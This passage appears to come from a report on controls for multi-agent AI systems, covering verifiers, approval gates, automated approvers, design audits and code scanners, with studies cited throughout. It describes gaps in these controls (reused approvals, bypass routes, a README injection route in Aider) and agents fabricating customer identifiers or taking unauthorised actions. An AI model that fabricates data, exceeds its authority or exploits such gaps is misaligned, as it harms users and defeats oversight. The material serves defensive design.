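A correct rejection is useful only if the agent can then do something better, or if stopping is an acceptable outcome. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They separated safe successes, where the agent did the task and followed the rules, from unsafe ones, where it reached the right final state but broke a rule on the way, for instance by not confirming the customer's identity.

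One study compared a plain agent with one that had a planner and a verifier. The verifier had the rules and checked each action before the agent could carry it out.

| Model and domain | Plain agent: all successes | Plain agent: safe successes | With verifier: all successes | With verifier: safe successes | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
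| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Together, the verifier and its planner at least doubled the cost, and the verifier rarely turned an unsafe success into a safe one. It worked as intended in one airline task, where it stopped an agent that was about to change a booking without an identity check. The agent then apologised, asked for the details and finished properly. Both models were small, and each team used a single model as planner, worker and verifier, so a team with stronger or more varied models might recover much more often.

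The system was also fail-open, meaning that if the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the agent's last one went ahead anyway. In the worked example earlier, only six of every 34 rejected results are correct, so accepting rejected work by default mostly lets through mistakes. Sah and colleagues recalculated their results as if the system had failed closed, ending the task at the third rejection. The change affected only 28 episodes and removed only one success.

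Default acceptance was too rare to explain why so many successes were unsafe, and the verifier's reported interception rate doesn't explain it either. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier reportedly intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Sah and colleagues attribute most retail violations to invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, when a customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A model that reads only the proposed action can't easily tell an invented customer number from a real one, so the verifier may have missed many of them.

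One proposal is to replace the judge's check on identifiers with a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. It hasn't been tested yet. The gate would resemble the check on access tokens described under typed interfaces, and it would need an exception for details the customer supplies, such as an order number read from an email.

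## Approval gates before consequential actions

An approval gate holds an action until a person or another designated authority permits it. A verifier checks only whether work is correct, so even if the shop's verifier works perfectly and accepts the discount feature, the owner may not want it on the website today, perhaps because the sale starts on Friday. Each approval covers one particular action, unlike a role's standing permission, which might cover every deployment.

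A deployment can pass a check for authorisation and fail one for correctness, as when the owner approves a release that contains a bug. The reverse happens when an agent does a job correctly but also does something nobody permitted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of office work in which agents often produced a correct deliverable but took an unauthorised action while doing so.

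### Choosing what needs approval

An action is a good candidate for approval if it is hard to reverse, costs a lot, or affects people and systems outside the team. For the shop, that might mean:

| Action | Approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the pricing file | No | The repository keeps the old version. |
| Deploy to the live website | Yes | Customers can place orders at once. |
| Refund £15 | No, up to a daily total | One refund is cheap, but a hundred are not. |
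| Email all 8,000 customers | Yes | Nobody can unsend it. |

Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, takes a similar approach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, because people can review the edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project need the model's approval. The destination can matter as much as the command, since uploading code to a public repository may leak it, while uploading it to the team's private repository is routine.

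A sandbox can remove the need for most approvals. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### What the approver sees

Most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A technical user may understand it, but the shop's owner probably won't. Even a short command can have effects that aren't visible in its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In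 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do.

An agent's own description of an action it wants approved is easier to read but may be wrong. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recommend that a trusted program generate the approval request from the tool call itself and label any explanation from the agent as untrusted. They tested both kinds of request on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% with the program's version. With the program's version, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The study didn't test human approvers, so the size of the benefit for them is unknown.

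The request should also indicate whether anyone can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests based on software practitioners' accounts of how they make these decisions.

### From proposal to log

Suppose an agent wants to refund £40 to a customer. A complete approval gate works in six steps:

1. The agent proposes the full call, including the order number, the amount and the card.
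2. A program generates the request from that call and shows it to the owner.
3. The owner approves or refuses, and the program treats silence as a refusal.
4. The program ties the approval to those exact arguments. It can do this by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the call that changes if any argument changes.
5. The program executes the stored call once and marks the approval as used.
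6. The program logs the call, the approver, the time and the number of executions.

Card payments in Europe already work like step 4. Kodathala and colleagues point out that under European rules, the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee shown, and changing either cancels the code.

If an approval covers only "a refund" or "this session", an agent can get approval for a £40 refund and then pay £400. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the programs that run agents and their tools. They could test whether a tool call can be changed after approval in eight of them. In four of those eight, something such as the code that resumes a paused run could change the call.

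Shah and Kathrotia argue that the approval record belongs in a store the agent can't edit, outside the prompt. Systems shorten an agent's transcript to save space and sometimes roll it back after an error, and either can erase an approval or the record that the agent has already used it.

### One approval, several executions

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes how step 5 can fail even when the system issues single-use tokens. A user approves a $500 transfer and it succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent can't tell whether the money has moved, so it requests the transfer again. The system correctly rejects the used token but then issues a new one for the same approval, so a second transfer goes through and the user pays $1,000 in total.

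The study measured how often agents make such repeat requests. Models from three families attempted 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, in 10,152 total runs.

| What happened after the first attempt | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the system restarted | 24% |
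| All runs | 39.8% |

These rates apply when something has already gone wrong, so they don't mean that 40% of ordinary payments would produce a repeat. Asking again isn't unreasonable either, since the first transfer might really have failed.

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy that counts executions per approval instead of per token. The program records an approval as "issued", changes it to "prepared" just before contacting the bank, and changes it to "committed" when the bank confirms. Only one request can move an approval from "issued" to "prepared", so a second agent cannot use the same approval. After a crash, the program retries with the same reference number, which works like the request key in the shop's handoffs. The remedy prevented every duplicate payment in the tests. If the bank ignores the reference number, the count still limits how many requests the program authorises, but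 a retry could move the money again.

The program also has to recognise the same action when an agent writes it differently. When Xu and colleagues added rules for each tool, the share of equivalent calls that got past the check as if they were new fell from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Delegation can also let agents use one approval more than once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The system can prevent this by reserving the item for one agent before either buys, as the single program that owned the ledger did with the company's budget.

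### Gates that pass separately and fail together

A system may have several gates, and some of them correct an action instead of only passing or blocking it. Suppose the shop's agents may spend up to £100 on an order without asking:

1. An agent proposes to buy 20 boxes at £4 each, for £80.
2. The spending gate compares £80 with the £100 limit and passes the order.
3. The data gate finds that the £4 price is out of date, replaces it with £6 and passes the order.
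4. The program places an order for £120.

A budget gate and a data-quality gate can both work as designed and still let an order exceed its spending cap if the order's cost is corrected after the budget check. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) simulates this problem with gates for authority, budget and data quality. In one case, an order worth 98.96 was under its cap of 111.88, but correcting the unit cost raised it to 124.80.

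The remedy is to run every gate again on the corrected order. When the simulated system did this, no order broke a limit in any of 30 simulations. When it ran the gates only once, it made the wrong decision on about 208 of roughly 10,000 orders per simulation. Besanson deliberately set the caps between the original and corrected values, so these figures show that the failure can happen but don't measure how common it is.

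The sequence matters when two gates can change the same action. If the spending gate could reduce the quantity and ran first, it would leave the £80 order alone, and the price correction would then push the total over the limit. If the price were corrected first, the spending gate would cut the order to 16 boxes, for £96. Besanson found that the two sequences gave different results in 86 of the 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets tested.

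Human approval should therefore come after all automatic corrections. If the owner approved the £80 order and the program had tied that approval to the order's arguments, the correction would void the approval and the owner would have to decide again. Wrong but plausible prices passed every gate in Besanson's system, even when it reran them.

### How people respond to requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate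 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated alternative. But even the fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, which suggests that sending fewer approval requests won't be enough if people can't see what they are approving.

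*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend over months in 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes made by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. The fall in comments fits habituation slightly better, but better code would also draw fewer comments.

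Many users get rid of approval requests altogether. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they still show that people read the plans. But a plan such as "refund the affected customers" doesn't specify the amounts, so the program can't tie the approval to exact arguments. The owner could instead approve a list of customers and amounts, and the program could check each refund against it.

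### Approvals that nobody answers

An approval gate also stops work while the approver is asleep or busy. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval requests often made long background sessions impossible. In the code-review study, the median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a more likely explanation than slower reading.

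If an approval gate let actions through after a deadline, they would all go ahead unreviewed while the owner was on holiday. It is safer to cancel the request or pass it to a named deputy, and to let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. When Claude Code's automated approver blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user, or ends the session if it is running where no user can respond.

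A late approval can also rest on outdated data. If an agent proposes a stock order on Friday and the owner approves it on Monday, the program needs to rerun the price and budget checks before buying.

### Placing people at the choices costliest to reverse

*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) takes the idea of requiring approval only for steps that are hard to reverse and applies it to research in economic theory. Its agents develop an economic model in stages, from refining the question to drafting the paper. Nine gates run by language models check for particular faults, such as a gap in a proof, but can only recommend going back. A researcher decides whether to go back and also reviews the work at six scheduled points.

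The strictest approval gate comes when the researcher must choose the equilibrium concept, the rule for what counts as a stable outcome when everyone responds to everyone else. Every later result depends on this choice, so a mistake means starting again. An exaggerated sentence in the conclusion, by comparison, is easy to correct at any time.

The evaluation compared the system with an ordinary session on five tasks, using the same model and prompt within each pair. A human economist and a model scored the papers without being told which system had produced them, and both preferred the same paper in every pair.

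| Task | Preferred version | Usefulness with gates (1 to 5) | Usefulness without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Without gates | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Drug procurement | With gates | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition and the economy | With gates | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Nutrition labels | With gates | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Food system | With gates | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The prompt for the nutrition-label task deliberately included a false premise, that the US candy market is a monopoly. The ordinary session built its theory on this premise. In the gated version, a reality check rejected the premise, the researcher confirmed the correction, and the agents switched to a model of two competing firms before building anything else.

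In the human-capital task, the gated system oversimplified the problem and left out much of what the evaluators found interesting. Its gates flagged some risky assumptions, but the most serious errors remained.

Five tasks are too few to put much weight on the scores, and the human evaluator knew the researchers. The gated system also received more expert help and used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the computing allowance. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of where the researcher stepped in from the effect of having someone step in at all. The nutrition-label case is the best evidence for placing gates early, because correcting the premise later would have meant rebuilding the theory.

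### Letting a model approve

A model can review actions immediately and without fatigue. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, a separate reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720 approval requests. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions interrupted the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle.

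These approvers do much worse when an action is harmless in itself but outside what the user wanted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on software maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the approver allowed it to delete some that belonged to a colleague. The three products' approvers allowed 54% to 93% of such out-of-scope actions.

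Most of these mistakes were hard to avoid, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
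|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope helped the working agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user may forget to mention a limit that seems obvious.

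When a model replaces the owner as approver, the check loses independence mainly because the model has only what somebody wrote down, while the owner knows what the request was supposed to mean. The model may also miss the same errors as the agent. In Qwen Code, the same model did the work and approved it.

Delegation makes the written record more misleading. If the shop's planner tells a coder to deploy, an approver that monitors only the coder may mistake the planner's instruction for the owner's. Anthropic's system therefore checks a task when one agent delegates it, while the owner's original request is still visible, and checks the subagent's actions again when the subagent returns its results.

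Automated approvers can also confuse permission with risk. With the scope stated, the Codex approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them. In 15 of those approvals, it cited the action being reversible or limited. But the user had no right to permit deleting a colleague's files, for example, even if the deletion could be reversed.

The shop could reasonably let a model approve routine commands within a written scope and leave deployments and mass emails to the owner. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated approver missed 17%. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but misread something the user had said as consent.

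## Auditing a design for missing controls

Each control covers only what passes through it, so a system can have all five kinds and still have gaps. In a design audit, the auditor looks for those gaps before they cause a failure by examining the architecture, meaning the prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and connecting code. This doesn't require traces of failed runs, which a new system won't have.

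### How to carry out an audit

1. List every role, tool, handoff, shared item and outside effect. An outside effect is a change beyond the team's own files, such as a payment or a new version of the website.
2. For each item, write down what could go wrong. MAST's 14 modes are useful prompts, though they don't cover everything.
3. Name the control that should prevent or catch each failure.
4. Find the code or setting that enforces the control, then look for other routes to the same result.
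5. Record the gap and who could close it.

The list of roles should include the program that runs the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the people who had labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent. An auditor who lists only agents could easily miss the same fault.

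The search for enforcing code and other routes leads to one of four findings.

| Finding | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing addresses the failure. | Any agent can save an old pricing file over a newer one. |
| Advisory | Only an instruction addresses it. | The reviewer's prompt says to run the code. |
| Bypassable | A program enforces the control, but another route avoids it. | The deployment tool requires approval, but a coder has the server's password. |
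| Covered | A program enforces the control on every route the auditor found. | The owner removes the password and every other route to the server. |

Advisory controls are easy to mistake for enforced ones because the rule is written down. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that agents load from their workspace, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control. A rule can also disappear during a run. In another study they cite, programs that summarise an agent's transcript to save space kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. A simple way to find advisory controls is to list every "must" and "never" in the prompts and look for the code that enforces each one.

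The auditor should also check whether the logs could show that a control had worked. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a log against a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" has three possible results: the agents followed the rule, they broke it, or nobody can tell. A single missing field can make the rule uncheckable, however many events the log contains. This may be a common problem, since Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay of existing agent logs, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times.

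### The shop's audit

Suppose the owner has made the deployment tool refuse any version of the code that lacks a recorded approval, but has changed nothing else. The auditor begins with an inventory.

| Kind of item | What the shop has |
|---|---|
| Roles | Planner, Coder A, Coder B, reviewer, and the program that runs them |
| Tools | File editor, command line, deployment tool |
| Handoffs | Owner to planner, planner to coders, coder to coder, coders to reviewer and back, planner to owner |
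| Shared items | The repository, including a file of approvals and a settings file that contains the web server's password |
| Outside effects | Changes to the live website and, through it, to customers' orders |

The next table goes through the possible failures. The numbers are MAST modes, and all 14 appear.

| Failure | Place | Expected control | What the design has | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
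| The planner guesses whether codes combine (2.2). | Owner to planner | A required field that sends "undecided" back to the owner | Free text | Absent |
| The feature breaks or drifts from the owner's request (1.1, 2.3). | Finished work | An acceptance check against the original request | A check against the planner's assignment | Absent |
| A coder approves its own work (1.2). | Approval file | Only the reviewer can write to the file. | A sentence in each prompt | Advisory |
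| A coder and the reviewer repeat themselves or don't stop (1.3, 1.5). | Review loop | A limit on rounds | A prompt that suggests three rounds | Advisory |
| The planner forgets what it has assigned (1.4, 2.1). | Planner's record | A task list stored outside the conversation | The conversation alone | Absent |
| Coder A doesn't mention the change to pence (2.4). | Coder to coder | A required field for the unit | Free text | Absent |
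| A coder ignores a rejection and ships anyway (2.5). | Live website | A gate that requires approval | The gate, plus a password that avoids it | Bypassable |
| A coder plans one edit and makes another (2.6). | Repository | Write access only to assigned files | Write access to everything | Absent |
| The planner declares the job finished too soon (3.1). | Planner to owner | A verifier decides when work is complete. | The planner decides. | Absent |
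| The reviewer skips a test or misreads the result (3.2, 3.3). | Review | A program runs test orders before any approval. | A prompt that says to run the code | Advisory |
| Coder B overwrites a correction (no mode). | Pricing file | A program rejects saves based on an old version. | Nothing | Absent |
| A feature goes live before the owner wants it (no mode). | Live website | The owner approves each release. | Nothing | Absent |
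| The reviewer crashes, and the program continues without a verdict (no mode). | Program that runs the agents | A missing verdict counts as a refusal. | Nobody has checked. | Unknown |

The auditor found eight controls absent, three advisory, one bypassable and one unknown. A forgotten assignment wastes time, but the password and the editable approval file each let unreviewed code reach customers, so the owner should fix those two first. Both repairs are small. The password can move to a store that only the deployment tool can read, and the approval file to one that only the reviewer can change.

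The owner might reasonably leave some gaps open. Limiting each coder to its assigned files, for example, would prevent some stray edits but would also stop a coder from fixing an obvious mistake elsewhere.

The approval file is a gap between two controls that each seem sound. The reviewer records a verdict on every version, and the deployment tool checks for one. Wang and colleagues give a condition for joining controls safely:

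Γ ∧ G₁ ⊨ A₂

Here Γ is what is true of the surroundings, G₁ is what the first control guarantees, A₂ is what the second assumes, and ⊨ means "is enough to establish". The deployment tool assumes that every approval on file came from the reviewer. The review step guarantees only that the reviewer's verdicts are on file, so the condition fails when a coder can also file an approval. In Wang and colleagues' own example, a test passes one version of a program and the release step then ships a later version.

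### Matching controls to errors

An audit would be easier if each MAST mode called for one particular control. Wang and colleagues examined how modes relate to controls in 95 failed runs, 88 from the public Who&When collection and seven from MAST's human-labelled traces. Claude read each run in full, assigned MAST modes and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure. It also judged which kinds of control could have detected the mistake and acted on it.

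The failure modes were a poor guide to how a failure began. Each of the 10 most common modes covered between 4 and 11 combinations of the stage of work and the kind of data affected. For example, incorrect verification appeared in 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread result and 2 with a defective brief.

These origins need different repairs. Requiring agents to store a source with every claim might stop a fabrication, but it wouldn't help in the runs where a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, because those agents never saw the real question. Comparing the handoff with the user's request might have helped there. The shop's table therefore records where each failure arose as well as its mode.

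The next table shows how often Claude judged that each kind of control would have reached the mistake. The percentages add up to more than 100 because several controls could reach the same mistake.

| Kind of control | Failed runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% | 11 |
| A task contract, which fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 67% | 17 |
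| Checking beliefs against the real files or websites before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for stopping stalled work | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Fixed rules applied to each action | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Enforced rules for coordination | 19% | 4 |

A judge could help in so many runs because the trace usually contained evidence of the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An auditor should therefore check what a verifier will read, since one that reads only the first agent's summary would miss most of this evidence.

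The auditor should also check what happens after an objection. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or data. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that it was in a loop and changed its next action, but it kept the belief that had caused the loop and returned to it.

These percentages come from one model's judgement. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls added, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of agreement with human annotators. They did compare Claude's choice of the earliest mistake with the step that people had marked as decisive, and found the two within one step of each other in 59% of the Who&When runs.

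The sample also contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how much good work a judge would have rejected. This matters because the only model in Im's study that caught every forbidden change also rejected most of the correct work. Nearly all the tasks were questions or programming exercises without outside effects, so approval gates and limits on actions probably look less useful than they would be for a team that handles payments.

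The 44 runs with incorrect verification also show a weakness of checklists. Each run included some kind of check, so an auditor who asked only "is there a verifier?" could have answered yes every time. A team that wants a good audit result can add a second reviewer running on the same model, which may not change any decisions. A checklist works better if it describes the expected control in detail, such as "a program runs test orders before any approval" instead of "review". Even then, the audit establishes only that the tests run, and the test orders may be too easy to expose a bug.

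### Lists of known risks

The shop's audit depended on somebody thinking of each failure. A list of known risks can help, and Gradient Institute prepared one for the Australian government as a follow-up to its earlier work on failure modes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort systems into three tiers by the rules that the agents are certain to share:

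- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as in the shop.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules, such as an online marketplace where the shop's agent negotiates with suppliers' agents.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act. This helps with the last step of an audit, because the shop's owner can't close every gap. For example, if a retry might charge a customer twice, only the payment provider can make its system recognise the duplicate. If the provider doesn't, the owner has to choose another provider, accept the risk, or stop letting agents take payments.

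Reid and colleagues describe their list as selective and limit it to failures that arise between two or more agents. An audit based on it alone would therefore miss much of what MAST covers, including agents that repeat steps or fail to recognize when to stop. A general list also won't include weaknesses specific to one system, such as the shop's server password being kept in the repository.

### What a scan of the code can find

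Software can find some missing controls. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a program that converts workflows from four common frameworks into one kind of graph, with steps as points and possible transitions as lines. The program can check whether any path reaches a destructive tool without human review, and it produces an example path if one does. The check takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. In 18 workflows chosen for the test, missing human review steps were common, as were dead ends and exits that no path could reach. The method suits human review steps well because the graph shows where they are, but it can't assess whether what an agent writes is true.

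*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that examines Python code and configuration files without running them. It checks whether text from a model can reach dangerous functions, looks for exposed passwords, and compares tool names across servers to find tools that imitate others. Two checks apply directly to teams of agents: whether agents authenticate each other, and whether their loops have a limit.

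Nian and colleagues report a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, which has 57 rules, produced 617 findings. It rated 269 of them (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from a model without validating it. These tools lack the typed interfaces described above or have very weak ones.

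Findings are only suspicions, however, and many turn out to be wrong. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on two other projects and checked the results by hand.

| Project | Confirmed by Agent Audit | Confirmed by AgentFuzz | Confirmed by AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Aider | 3 | 0 | 8 |

On Langflow, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. On Aider, it found three real flaws among many false alarms. The comparison covers only two projects, and Lv and colleagues developed AgentLens, the tool that did better. But their explanation for Agent Audit's false alarms is convincing: a scan of the code can't establish whether an agent will ever reach a risky function, or whether another safeguard will stop it first.

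AgentLens instead maps possible routes from an outside input to a dangerous operation, then runs the agent to see whether an attack along each route succeeds. It tested 70 routes in five coding agents and confirmed 44 flaws, taking about 40 minutes per agent. One flaw was in Aider, at the handoff where an "architect" model passes its plan to an "editor" model. Instructions hidden in a project's README file could pass through this handoff into the generated code. The code that connects the two models switches off a check on the architect's output.

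Confirmation can miss real flaws, because a route that the tool fails to test looks the same as a safe one. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, with no false alarms. Unconfirmed findings also aren't necessarily harmless, since a tool that passes unchecked text to the command line may be out of reach today but become reachable when someone gives it to another agent. It makes sense to repair confirmed flaws first and recheck the unconfirmed ones whenever the design changes.

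### What frameworks leave to the developer

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) tests whether popular frameworks supply a basic control that an auditor may assume they have. It examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. In each framework, the audit looked for a fixed check that runs after the model writes a tool call and before the call takes effect. The check must examine the actual values in the call and refuse the call if it can't establish permission.

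None of the three had such a check by default. They limit which tools an agent can see, what form its arguments must take, or what a payment key can be used for. Suppose the shop gives an agent a refund tool that accepts a customer number and an amount. The framework can hide the tool from the coders and require the amount to be a number, but it doesn't check whether this agent may refund £400 to this customer. Unless the developer adds that check, someone who misleads the model can get it to make the payment with the shop's authority, which is the confused-deputy problem again.

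The paper doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. It reports no attack on a live service and treats the missing check as the developer's responsibility. Its result applies only to particular versions of the public code. The practical lesson for an auditor is to record "the framework handles it" as unknown until someone finds the code that does.

### Routes around a control

To tell whether an agent can bypass a control, an auditor needs a list of the other routes the agent could take. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, identify 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect. For example, an agent can call a tool over the web, run a command, open a network connection directly, delegate to another agent, or schedule a job that starts after the current call has ended. They then determine which of these paths a control could check in each of eight layouts.

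| Position of the control | Paths it should check, of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| A gateway between the agent and web-based tools | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 blocked |
| A gateway that also handles tools on the same machine | 3, and 1 blocked |
| Inside the agent's own program (three layouts) | 5 |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

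The counts leave out paths whose coverage depends on how a system is set up. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the layouts with narrower coverage. In the shop, a gateway might check every call to the deployment tool and still miss a script that Coder B left running in the background.

A control in the kernel covers far more paths but has much less information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call led to this or what the agent was trying to do. It could block access to the settings file, but it couldn't check whether a refund was justified.

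Toyoda and colleagues also measured some of this coverage by replaying 15 fixed actions without a language model and comparing each control's log with a separate record of what the operating system did. Permission checks inside the agent's program and a gateway in front of its tools together covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including writing files and reading credentials, went ahead unchecked.

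By contrast, ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Nobody ran the two set-ups together, but combined they would have covered all but one of the actions, a network message of a type that ActPlane doesn't monitor. The 13 in the table is an upper limit because, as ActPlane's result shows, a real product checks only the events its developers chose to monitor.

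The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on reasoning. "Checked" means only that an action passed through the control, so a gateway that approves everything would get the same score as one that makes good decisions.

### Using a language model as the auditor

A multi-agent system's prompts may run to thousands of lines, and few people will reread them all after every change. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude audit the instructions for a working pipeline of seven Claude agents that handled software tickets. Claude compared the 7,152 lines, in eight files, against a checklist that covered version numbers, data formats, permissions, labels, schedules and contradictions. Calboreanu then corrected the errors and repeated the audit.

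The audit took nine rounds, which found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, or 51 in all. The most serious turned up in the eighth round. One agent was instructed to write a field called `priority_score`, but the next was instructed to read one called `fix_priority`, so it might have received no priorities, without any error message. Finding this kind of mismatch requires comparing prompts, and all five turned up in the fourth round or later, after Claude had begun to read several files together.

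The numbers don't show how many rounds another system would need. The checklist and the choice of files changed during the study, and Calboreanu finalized the checklist only afterwards. Some later defects may therefore have been found because the audit method improved, not because the audit was repeated. Nobody tested whether a single pass through all eight files with the final checklist would have found the same defects. One clean round is weak evidence that no defects remain, since the sixth round found one defect and the seventh found four. Calboreanu recommends stopping after two clean rounds in a row.

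A clean result would mainly show that the files agree with each other. All eight could omit an approval gate and still be consistent. The files are also instructions, so a permission that appears correctly in every one of them may still not be enforced. For the shop, this kind of audit could find that the planner and the coders use different names for a price field, but it wouldn't find the server password unless somebody added the settings file and a suitable question.

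Claude had also helped write the instructions it audited, and a model may miss the same things when auditing that it missed when writing. Calboreanu tested this by planting five defects in 114 lines of invented instructions and having models from four companies audit them, three times per model.

| Model | Average defects found, of 5 | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | Nothing |
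| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.67 | A mismatched field, in one of three runs |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.00 | An outdated reference, in all three runs |

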